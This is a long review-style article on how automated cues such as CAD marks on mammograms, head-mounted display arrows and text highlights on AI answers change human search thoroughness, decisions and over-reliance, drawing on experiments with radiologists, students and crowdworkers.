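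Two conference abstracts describe attempts to reduce early quitting. In *Early quitting in visual search*, when the cue was wrong, people missed fewer targets if it appeared before the display than if it was a red circle, but when the cue was right, they found only 72% of the targets, compared with 92% with the circle. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, people had to press a key three times to report that there was no target. They searched longer and missed fewer targets, though some may have answered "present" more readily to avoid the extra key presses.

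### Objects that are never the target

Moher had first found early quitting with objects that people had no reason to look at. In the basic task of *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search* (2020), people looked for a vertical blue line among tilted ones. In half of the displays, one of the lines was red and four times as large as the others, and it appeared a tenth of a second later. The red line was never the target, and it was equally likely to appear whether or not a target was present. It still made people answer faster that there was no target and miss more targets. Moher found this in an experiment with 200 people, in another with 200 people and rarer targets, and in a third with 75 people and different shapes.

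The red line was a neutral cue to whether the display contained a target, so a cue can be neutral and still change the rest of the search. The title of the 2023 paper by Lawrence, Paas and colleagues, *Delayed onsets are not necessary for generating distractor quitting thresholds effects*, indicates that the effect also occurs when the distracting object appears at the same time as everything else. According to *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, telling people to favour speed or accuracy changes the size of the effect but doesn't abolish it.

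These results are hard to reconcile with the circle experiment, in which unreliable circles sometimes surrounded the target but did not make people quit early. Moher and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen to look at the circled letter, whereas the red line drew their attention involuntarily. The thin circle may also have been less conspicuous than the large red line. If people quit early both deliberately and involuntarily, a fainter mark could reduce the involuntary quitting, but people might still search less because they trust the mark.

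In Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, 40 people did the red-line task while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When there was no target, they viewed about 6% less of the display if it contained a red line. The line also raised misses from 4.2% to 6.5%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people mostly avoided looking at it. They looked at it in 13% of displays, compared with 30% for a randomly chosen ordinary line.

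Part of the reduction in searching was harmless. The red line replaced one of the eight lines, leaving only seven that could be the target, so a slightly faster "no target" answer would make sense even for someone who checked every blue line. But this can't explain why people missed more targets. Shaikh and colleagues think that ignoring the red line used up working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind briefly, and left less of it to guide the search.

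The red line carried no information about the target, yet it increased both search errors, in which people did not look at the target, and misses in which they did. Search errors were about twice as common overall, and the line did not significantly change the balance between the two types. Shaikh and colleagues call every miss after a look a decision error, so their count includes cases in which the person didn't recognise the target.

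Researchers also dispute whether such objects make people settle for less evidence before they quit. Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025), in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, argue that the objects instead change how quickly evidence builds up. In their experiments, the usual pattern reversed when the conspicuous object shared features with the target. Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target*, likewise found that a shared feature made people search longer when there was no target. On Becker and colleagues' account, an object that looks nothing like the target makes the display as a whole seem to contain no target, so people still require as much evidence as before but seem to reach that amount sooner.

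### Radiologists' eye movements with AI

Radiologists also look at less of an image when they have an aid. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues had 12 Dutch screening radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, first unaided and then with AI at least 52 days later. The software showed an overall risk category as soon as a case opened, but it showed its marks, each with a suspicion score, only after the radiologist clicked a button.

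| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. This chance and the time spent looking at the cancer both rose significantly, while coverage fell significantly. The other differences could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues counted everything within 2.5 degrees of each fixation as covered. They attribute the low coverage percentages partly to the large monitor, which showed all four images at once.

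The radiologists did not look at the cancers any sooner with AI, probably because they first searched on their own before asking for the marks. But even that search may have been less thorough than usual. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports that they covered 7.5% of the breast before they asked for the marks and 4.7% afterwards. The 7.5% is well below the 11.1% they covered when no marks were coming. One possible explanation is a safety-net effect, in which people search less carefully at first because they expect help later (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019, *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*). However, the radiologists had already seen the risk category, so a reassuring category could also have made them stop sooner.

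Gommers also sorts the missed cancers by type of error. Misses fell from 165 to 115 in 900 readings. The published percentages imply that search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors from about 94 to 81. So only about a fifth of the improvement came from cancers the radiologists would otherwise not have looked at. This is a rough estimate, since the shares of each error type did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

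The reduction in coverage may have done no harm. Experienced radiologists tend to cover less of an image than beginners and still perform better. The radiologists also always read the cases without AI first, so they may have needed to search less the second time because the images were somewhat familiar. The study provides little evidence about cancers the software missed, because the software placed none of the 75 cancers in its lowest risk category. Four cancers were in the next category up, and radiologists recalled those women 22 times in 48 readings without AI and 19 times with it, a difference too small to conclude much from.

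*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how readers handle cancers that AI misses. Ten British screening readers judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. For these cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Their fixation rate also fell, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

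*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort". But the readers made only about 6% fewer fixations per second, which seems too small a change to explain a loss of 32 percentage points. It could explain the loss if they had looked away from exactly the places where the unmarked cancers were, but a fixation rate doesn't show where people looked. They might equally have looked at the cancers and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance.

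Something other than search affected readers when the AI falsely flagged healthy women. Specificity in these cases rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such woman. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked something for recall. Only two did after the software marked three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The marks gave readers more reason to look at those places, but the low scores probably reassured them about what they saw.

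Readers can take longer on cases with marks. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for those with at least four. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of CT colonography, which reconstructs the inside of the colon from X-rays. In that study, marks drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner but made them spend longer on the scans. The total time may therefore rise even when readers spend less time on unmarked areas. For example, if a reader adds ten seconds to inspect marks and takes five seconds off her own search, the case takes five seconds longer.

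### Cues in head-mounted displays

A head-mounted display can place a cue directly over the wearer's view of the world, a technique called augmented reality. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model to predict how much time this saves. A person who checks *n* similar objects one by one will, on average, find the target halfway through:

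search time = *a* + *nT*/2

Here *T* is the time she needs to inspect and reject one object, and *a* is the time she needs to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the search time falls to *a* + *T*. In an earlier experiment, an arrow that always pointed to the target cut the average search from ten seconds to five. Warden and colleagues estimate that *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* a third of a second, so almost all of the time that remained with the arrow was spent confirming and responding. She could go much faster only by checking the object less carefully, which would change her decision rather than her search.

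Warden and colleagues then tested what happens when such cues are sometimes wrong. Fifty-six people searched a room with 48 objects for one they had just seen in a picture. They searched unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other.

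The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, which showed people what to look for but not where it was. But the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong. The picture had an advantage here because people could compare it directly with the object in front of them, whereas those with an arrow or a map had to rely on memory. Someone who follows a wrong arrow and accepts the object it points to has looked at that object and misjudged it. She then stops searching and so misses the real target.

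A cue can also make people miss objects it does not mark, even when the cue is right. Warden and colleagues describe a study in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. The cue appeared either on a hand-held screen or as an arrow in a head-mounted display. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, but hurt performance more when it pointed to something harmless. Head-mounted cues also made soldiers less likely to detect uncued, high-priority threats. A soldier could therefore respond correctly to the cued target and still miss a more dangerous threat nearby.

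Researchers call this attentional tunnelling: a person concentrates on what the display shows and attends less to the rest of the scene. It also affects pilots. Warden and colleagues cite a review of head-up displays, which project flight information onto the pilot's forward view. When the symbols lined up with objects outside, the displays were especially helpful, but they also made pilots worse at noticing events that the display did not show. In a military study, a realistic three-dimensional display helped people with tasks in their current field of view but made them more likely to miss events outside it.

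In that last case, people may not have turned to look. Soldiers who missed a threat near the cued target could instead have had inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. It also affected most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla in the CT scan, although no cue had distracted them. Cues may make inattentional blindness more common, but detection rates alone don't show how often the soldiers looked at the threats they missed.

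### Which of these are effects on search alone?

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe measured reductions in coverage, as did Gommers and colleagues. These are changes in search, whatever caused them, because coverage concerns only where people looked. Some of the additional misses in the red-line experiment were also search effects, because people's eyes never reached the target. The misses in the circle experiment, the unmarked cancers in the British AI study and the soldiers' uncued threats could each have come from search, judgement or both. If mammogram readers had looked at most of the additional unmarked cancers they missed, telling them to search the whole breast would do little to prevent such misses.

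## When is the effect on decisions large, small or absent?

A cue changes a decision only if it moves the reader's suspicion across her threshold for acting. The reader in the earlier example recalls any woman whose chance of cancer exceeds 5%, and her software marks 90% of cancers and 20% of benign findings. If those rates hold for every finding, whether a mark changes her decision depends on how suspicious she was before she saw it.

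| Chance of cancer before the cue | If marked | If not marked | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.06% | No recall either way |
| 3% | 12% | 0.4% | Recall only if marked |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% | Recall only if marked |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | Recall either way |

The software determines her decision on findings to which she initially assigns a probability between about 1% and 30%. A more informative aid widens this range, and more findings fall within it when the findings are more ambiguous. Real readers don't calculate like this, so the conditions need testing by experiment.

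### Ambiguous targets

In the best example of an absent effect, students searched for a T among Ls. Yellow squares helped them find more faint Ts without making them more willing to report one. The squares were neutral and the target was unambiguous, and either could explain the result.

Ambiguity is hard to vary by itself in medical studies, because software, like readers, detects ambiguous cancers less reliably. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. Earlier readers had judged all the films normal, but 31 of the women were found to have cancer before their next screening. In hindsight, 11 of the cancers were clear misses and 20 showed only minimal signs. The software marked 10 of the 11 clear misses but only 5 of the other 20, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of ambiguity with the effect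 of having a mark.

With the aid, the radiologists identified cancers in 42% of readings instead of 32%, and recalled healthy women in 24% instead of 17%. These rates give a discriminability (d′) of about 0.5 with and without the aid, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.71 to 0.45 with it. The aid may have made the radiologists more willing to call a finding suspicious. Or, in women with and without cancer, the marks may have led them to more spots that they would have found suspicious even without a mark, had they noticed them.

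### Cancers called benign

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tried to separate finding a mass from judging it by asking participants whether they saw a mass in each image and, if so, whether it was cancerous or benign. Forty people without medical training learned to recognise four spiky cancers and four smoother benign masses. They then viewed 400 mammograms, half of which had one of these masses pasted into the breast tissue. A red box surrounded the mass in 60% of the images that had one, appeared elsewhere in 20%, and was absent from the other 20%. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

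Participants missed the fewest masses when the box was in the right place and the most when it was in the wrong place. The box affected detection more for cancers, which were harder to detect than benign masses. Placing a box on an image without a mass also increased false alarms.

The box also affected answers to the second question. When it was in the wrong place, participants who had reported a mass were more likely to call a cancer benign, but no more likely to call a benign mass cancerous. The position of the box accounted for 22% of the variation in these errors that other factors did not explain, and the difference between cancers and benign masses was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Kunar and Watson conclude that the cue appears to have changed the decision even after people had found a mass. Perhaps a mass outside the box seemed less dangerous because the software had not marked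 it.

However, participants never had to show where the mass was. Suppose one of them overlooks the cancer, looks inside the misplaced box and takes the ordinary tissue there for a mass. She reports a mass, sees no spikes and calls it benign. This would count as a cancer that she found and misjudged, although she never found it. If the image had contained a benign mass, the same mistake would have counted as a correct answer. Such mistakes would therefore produce more errors for cancers but not for benign masses, which is the pattern in the data. The false alarms on images without a mass show that people did sometimes mistake the contents of a box for a mass.

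Kunar and Watson also report finding this result in only some of their laboratory's experiments, and say that future work must establish when cues affect the decision. The result suggests that cues can affect decisions, but the evidence would be much stronger if participants were asked to point to the mass.

### Reliability, real and believed

In the experiment with circled letters, a wrong circle made people miss more Ts when the circles were usually right than when they were usually wrong. Kunar and Watson instead kept the accuracy of their boxes fixed and changed what people believed about it. In the experiment above, half of the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that a wrong box was likely to make them miss a cancer. This mild warning had no detectable effect.

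A second experiment, with 40 new people and only cancers as targets, used blunter instructions. One group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. The group told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over boxes on healthy images. It did not miss significantly more cancers when the box was in the right place. The differences in misses and false alarms are each weak evidence (p = 0.04 and 0.03), but the difference in d′ for wrong boxes is more convincing (p < 0.001).

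Kunar and Watson expected a warning to make people search more thoroughly. But the warned group answered in 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 for the encouraged group, so they can't have searched for longer. They may have given the box less weight, or moved on from it sooner and spent the time searching elsewhere. The study had no group without instructions about the boxes, so encouraging one group may have contributed as much to the gap as warning the other.

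The warning weakened the influence of the boxes but didn't remove it. Kunar and Watson take this as evidence that people can't easily ignore such cues. But in this experiment, 76% of images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 21% of those without one, so anyone who noticed this and wanted to be accurate had good reason to keep using the boxes despite the warning. Kunar and Watson consider testing boxes that are always wrong, but these would also be informative, because each would rule out a location. Boxes unrelated to the cancers would better test whether people can ignore a cue.

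People's general attitudes to automation predicted how they used it in one study but not in another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. But in a 2026 study of military aviators by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, neither a person's general trust in automation nor their trust at the time predicted how much they used it.

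### Prevalence

People miss rare targets disproportionately often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The message matters* (2024) cites evidence that it affects expert mammogram readers too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Kunar and Watson describe two causes. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one. Early stopping seems important, since *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many of the misses to people never inspecting the target.

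Prevalence, the share of images with a cancer, also changes how strongly a mark indicates cancer before someone has looked inside it. The table shows this for different prevalences, using the rates from Kunar and Watson's second experiment.

| Images with a cancer | Boxes that surround a cancer | Unboxed images with a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 21% |
| 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.4% | 1% | 0.1% |

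Cancer is so rare in real screening that a reader who dismissed every mark without looking would be right 99 times in 100, and she might well learn to discount marks. But once she has examined a finding, her own estimate should already account for that rarity, and a mark should still multiply her odds by as much as it would if cancer were common. Low prevalence is therefore no reason to ignore a mark when she is undecided, even though she should expect most marks to be false.

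Kunar and Watson repeated their blunt instructions with cancers in 10% of images. The warning again reduced false alarms over boxes (p = 0.005), but this time it did not significantly reduce misses. They think warnings are too weak to overcome the low-prevalence effect. The comparison with the earlier experiment is only a rough one, though, because the later one used different people, showed them 1,000 images instead of 200 and allowed more time for each. It also can't show whether people missed the remaining cancers because they stopped searching early or because they demanded more evidence.

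### Expertise

Novices may rely on marks more than radiologists do. Kunar and Watson cite a study by Hupse and colleagues in which more experienced readers relied on them less. This makes sense if experts learn more from the film itself and are undecided about fewer findings.

The British trial seems to show the opposite, since the aid apparently harmed the most skilled readers most. Both results could be right, because how often readers change their minds doesn't determine whether those changes are correct. A novice who often follows the marks can gain if the software judges better than she does, while an expert who rarely follows them may still lose if she gives way mainly on difficult cases where her own judgement was better.

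Experience reading mammograms is also different from experience using the aid. According to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had a detection aid by 2016, so many readers there have had years to learn how it behaves. Long use could lead a reader to discount false marks or to trust the absence of a mark, and comparisons of senior and junior readers can't separate these effects from skill at reading mammograms.

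### Workload and time pressure

A hurried reader spends less time on each finding and is less sure of it, so a mark can determine more of her decisions, and it may be sensible for her to rely on the marks more. In the USAARL study, aviators complied with the automation more when their cognitive workload was higher. In the annotation experiment, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, but this may have had nothing to do with what they believed about the answer.

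Marks can have an effect without time pressure. Kunar and Watson's participants used less than two of the ten seconds available and were still influenced by the boxes. It is unclear whether time pressure increases the effect of a plain location mark, because experiments on time pressure have tended to use aids that supply an answer. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave people five or ten seconds to inspect an X-ray of a bag. On half of the trials, people had help from a diagnostic aid that was right 85% of the time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), people estimated the percentage of tumour cells on a slide, first alone and then after seeing the AI's estimate.

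In the luggage experiment, participants had to uncover the image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much each person had seen before deciding. Researchers could repeat this with location marks instead of the diagnostic aid to test whether hurried people leave more of the image covered or judge what they have uncovered differently.

### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

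Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, hold that a faulty aid does less harm if it only gathers information than if it recommends an answer. They often start from the model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software at these stages might draw attention to an abnormal symptom, diagnose the condition, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. In this model, a detection mark belongs to the first stage and a diagnostic score to the second.

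A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree meant either automating a later stage or automating more within a stage. People generally performed better with more automation while it worked (average rank correlation 0.51), but worse after it failed (−0.34). In six of the experiments, the more automated system went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations in those six were 0.68 and −0.90, and Onnasch and colleagues conclude that automating the choice of action makes people much more vulnerable to failures. The −0.90 is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure.

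These results give a designer of search cues limited guidance. The automation broke down completely, so people had to take over the task by hand, whereas software that marks the wrong place gives no sign that it has failed. The critical distinction was also between diagnosis and action, and detection marks and diagnostic scores both fall under diagnosis. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason not to let software recommend recalls, but only a weak reason to prefer plain marks to marks with scores. Onnasch and colleagues also did not find a degree of automation below which benefits came without costs. Their evidence supports a smaller effect from aids at early stages, but a search-only design requires no effect at all.

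Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They presented data from simulated process control that they believe contradict the trade-off, but its defenders reply that the simulation and its measures were too limited to do so. A newer experiment with pilots, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), compared recommendations with support given throughout the decision process. Its results challenge the common assumption that decision aids should centre on recommendations, but the support throughout the process involved much more than pointing to a place.

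In threat assessment, it can be hard to guide search without also influencing the decision. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and Smith asked people to detect hostile behaviour by a ship, with an aid that highlighted the ship an algorithm rated most likely to be hostile. People often complied with the aid, which made them faster and more accurate, although they still detected hostile ships less well than they could have. Telling them why the aid had highlighted a ship made little difference. Highlighting the likeliest ship also suggests an answer to the question of which ship is hostile, although the researchers call this an attention aid. Hostile intentions are also more ambiguous than a T among Ls, because a person can watch the right ship and still be unsure what it is doing.

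### Readers who ignore correct marks

Readers can also respond too little to automated cues. In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012), eight radiologists read 300 mammography exams with and without a detection aid. Sixty-six of the exams contained cancers that readers had missed in practice. At least one of two radiologists could see each cancer in hindsight, according to Health Imaging's *AJR*, a trade report on the study. On average, the eight radiologists ignored 71% of the aid's correct marks.

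This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that marks always sway decisions. If a mark made any finding look much more suspicious, the radiologists should have acted on more of the marked findings. The result is closer to what we would expect if the marks only guided search. A reader who looked at every marked place but judged by the film alone would still dismiss every cancer that had looked harmless to her before. Without eye tracking, though, we can't be certain that the radiologists examined the marked places at all.

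The radiologists did not disregard the aid altogether, either. *Clinically missed cancer* reports that their sensitivity rose by 9.9% and the rate at which they called women back (the recall rate) rose by 12.1%, while a combined measure of accuracy barely improved (p = 0.06). *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a similar pattern in a study by Freer and Ulissey. Radiologists in that study rejected 97.4% of the marks, yet the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers they found rose by 19.5%. Both increases could come from search, judgement or a mixture of the two.

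A mark can also change a reader's opinion without changing her decision. If she estimates a 0.5% chance that a finding is cancer and a mark raises this to 2.2%, her estimate more than quadruples, but she still sends the woman home. The record would show only that she ignored the mark. The 71% therefore limits how often marks could have changed decisions in that study, but not how often they changed a reader's opinion.

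Nishikawa and colleagues' radiologists often dismissed correct marks, but that result doesn't show how they would respond to wrong or missing ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which tests AI advice on puzzles, separately scores how often people agree with the AI when it is right and how often they recover when it is wrong. The clearest change in the British trial came on films with no marks, so a reader who dismisses nearly every mark may still be reassured when there are none.

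## Do highlights in text change what readers conclude?

A person can usually read all of a text, such as a one-page chatbot answer with a false sentence in it, whereas a radiologist may never look at the part of a mammogram that contains a small cancer. A highlight can still lead someone to read a passage she would have skimmed, but in a short text it mostly affects how much weight she gives that passage against the rest. Search and interpretation are also harder to separate in text, because her conclusion often depends on several passages.

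Suppose a file contains six independent pieces of evidence about a claim. Three each double the odds that the claim is true, and three each halve them. A reader who starts at 50% and weighs all six ends at 50%. If an aid highlights only the three favourable passages and she reads nothing else, she ends at 89% (odds of 8 to 1). If it highlights only the other three, she ends at 11%. As in the simulation of home values, her conclusion depended on which passages were selected, even though she judged everything she read correctly. A mark that affects only search is less able to do this on a mammogram, where a reader can largely judge each patch by itself.

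### Good and bad highlights

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, paid online workers to classify Amazon reviews and research paper abstracts, for example by judging whether a paper described technology for online social interaction. Earlier workers had highlighted the passages they based their own answers on, and two researchers rated each highlight as good, suboptimal, neutral (no help in deciding) or bad (likely to suggest a wrong answer). In the main experiment, 1,337 workers made about 14,000 judgements, either without highlights or with highlights of varying quality.

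Good highlights often saved time but did not significantly improve accuracy. When workers classified six long abstracts per page, highlights cut the median time per abstract from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, while median accuracy stayed at 67%. Both times are far too short to properly read an abstract of more than 2,000 characters, so the workers must have been skimming. Highlights can therefore affect search even in a text that people could read in full.

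But bad highlights could make workers less accurate. The table shows F1 scores for the question about social technology. F1 combines the share of relevant papers that workers identified with the share of their "relevant" answers that were right. Workers without highlights scored 0.72.

| Share of abstracts with useful highlights | Score with bad highlights | Score with neutral highlights | Score with good highlights |
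|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.70 | – |
| One third | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Two thirds | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All | – | – | 0.74 |

Neutral highlights also drew attention away from the passages that mattered, but scores with them stayed close to 0.72. This suggests that bad highlights did harm because of what the highlighted words implied, not only because they distracted people. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an abstract that contains a misleading passage may be harder to classify even without highlights, and F1 depends on how many relevant papers each group contains.

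### Faster checking of AI answers

People now often use highlights to check what an AI has written. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models repeat a question with its key facts tagged, then tag the same facts wherever they appeared in the answer. Readers saw the tags as coloured highlights, which let them trace each fact back to the question. The researchers asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, to questions about arithmetic or a short passage of text. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

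| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 s | 47 s |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students with highlights worked faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. If a wrong answer counts as the target, these averages give a discriminability (d′) of 1.39 without highlights and 1.14 with them, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.11 to 0.45. With highlights, students were worse at telling wrong answers from right ones and more reluctant to call an answer wrong.

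Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Students had two minutes per answer, and Nguyen and colleagues counted a time-out as a verdict of "incorrect". The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often and got credit for rejecting wrong answers it had not finished checking. But time-outs would also have made that group reject more right answers, and the groups differed by only six points on those. Time-outs could explain the whole difference only if students ran out of time mainly on wrong answers.

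The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Scores varied widely between students. If the published spreads are standard deviations in two groups of equal size, the loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise the share of correct verdicts in most real tasks, because AI answers are usually right. Based on the figures in the table, highlights raise this share once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. But the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of checking, because the purpose of checking is to catch wrong answers. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a student judges about 82 correctly with highlights and 78 without them, while a student who accepted every answer unread would judge 90 correctly. Of the ten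 wrong answers, the student with highlights accepts four or five, and the student without them accepts about three.

Two of the wrong answers that students accepted show how this can happen. In one, the AI counted only two of the three field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter and didn't highlight the third, which came at the end of the passage. Students who relied on the highlights may not have looked for another. In the other, the AI took the right facts from the question but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. This mistake was in the answer itself, so students who read that line and still accepted the answer overlooked it.

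### Marking what the AI is unsure of

Highlights can instead point to words that may be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 programmers corrected faulty code written by an AI. They did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the words and symbols the AI had given a low probability, and one with highlights on those that most earlier programmers had changed.

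The programmers responded strongly to highlights based on earlier edits, leaving 35% of the highlighted items unchanged, compared with 54% of the same items without highlights. Highlights based on the AI's own probabilities made little difference, with 74% of items left unchanged when highlighted and 77% when not. Many of these highlights marked code that was plainly correct, and one programmer called them noise. The programmers evidently did not edit code merely because it was highlighted, and they could run tests at any time to check a highlight before acting on it.

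The experiment gives no real sign that the absence of a highlight falsely reassured programmers. The paper reports that they left 87% of *unhighlighted* items unchanged when they had the highlights based on earlier edits, compared with 79% of all items when they had no highlights. But the 79% includes the items that programmers most wanted to change. If those are excluded, the published averages imply that programmers without highlights also left about 87% unchanged.

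The results for medical questions are more worrying. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult questions with AI answers, half of which were right. One group saw a red background behind uncertain words, darker where the AI was less sure. The others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or no information about uncertainty. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

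People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no display of uncertainty (p ≤ 0.05). The highlights were meant to encourage doubt but seem to have made people more likely to agree with the AI. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so accuracy did not improve.

One possible reason is that the words *without* a red background looked safe, though Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The risk is greatest with errors the AI makes confidently. Many methods measure uncertainty by asking the AI the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, so a false claim that it repeats every time receives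 no highlight. Unmarked cancers pose the same problem.

The diagram did not raise agreement, but people who saw it followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives lower rates for the diagram group elsewhere. The drop resembles the early quitting that cues cause in visual search, except that here people looked less for evidence outside the answer. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain their different effects.

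A highlight can also mark something other than importance or doubt. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), some reviewers saw parts of a program highlighted and labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same parts unlabelled. As the title indicates, reviewers who saw the labels took more time but did not scrutinise the code more closely. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) proposes highlighting contradictions within an AI's explanation. In one of its studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained such contradictions, though these were not highlighted.

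### Evidence without a verdict

If a stated verdict sways people, an aid might work better by showing only the evidence it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their software checks a sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web and selecting quotes. It then explains its reasoning, labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate, and reports its confidence. The researchers could hide any of these parts from the people checking the sentence.

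The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which the software was unsure. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so people had a good chance of improving on it. One group of raters worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different display. The groups averaged 72 people. All raters could do their own research, and those who saw a display received repeated warnings that it might be misleading.

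| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI label right | AI label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The percentages are the shares of sentences that raters judged correctly, and the 45% is inferred from the published results for the other sentences. Search results and quotes helped when the AI's label was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and labels helped more when the AI was right, but raters did much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. Raters who also saw a confidence score were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but still did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

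A label alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, but a label with a confidence score did. Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because raters ignored the large amount of text. Raters were significantly more accurate overall with quotes than with no assistance, but not significantly more accurate than with the full display. The main advantage of showing evidence alone is therefore in which mistakes people made.

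The selected quotes may still have influenced raters' judgement. Raters who saw only the search results, without the quotes, scored 68.7%, hardly better than unaided raters. The quotes probably helped because the AI had chosen them well, although scores with and without them did not differ significantly. Jain and colleagues note that the quotes may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Quotes that all supported the wrong conclusion might have done as much harm as a wrong label.

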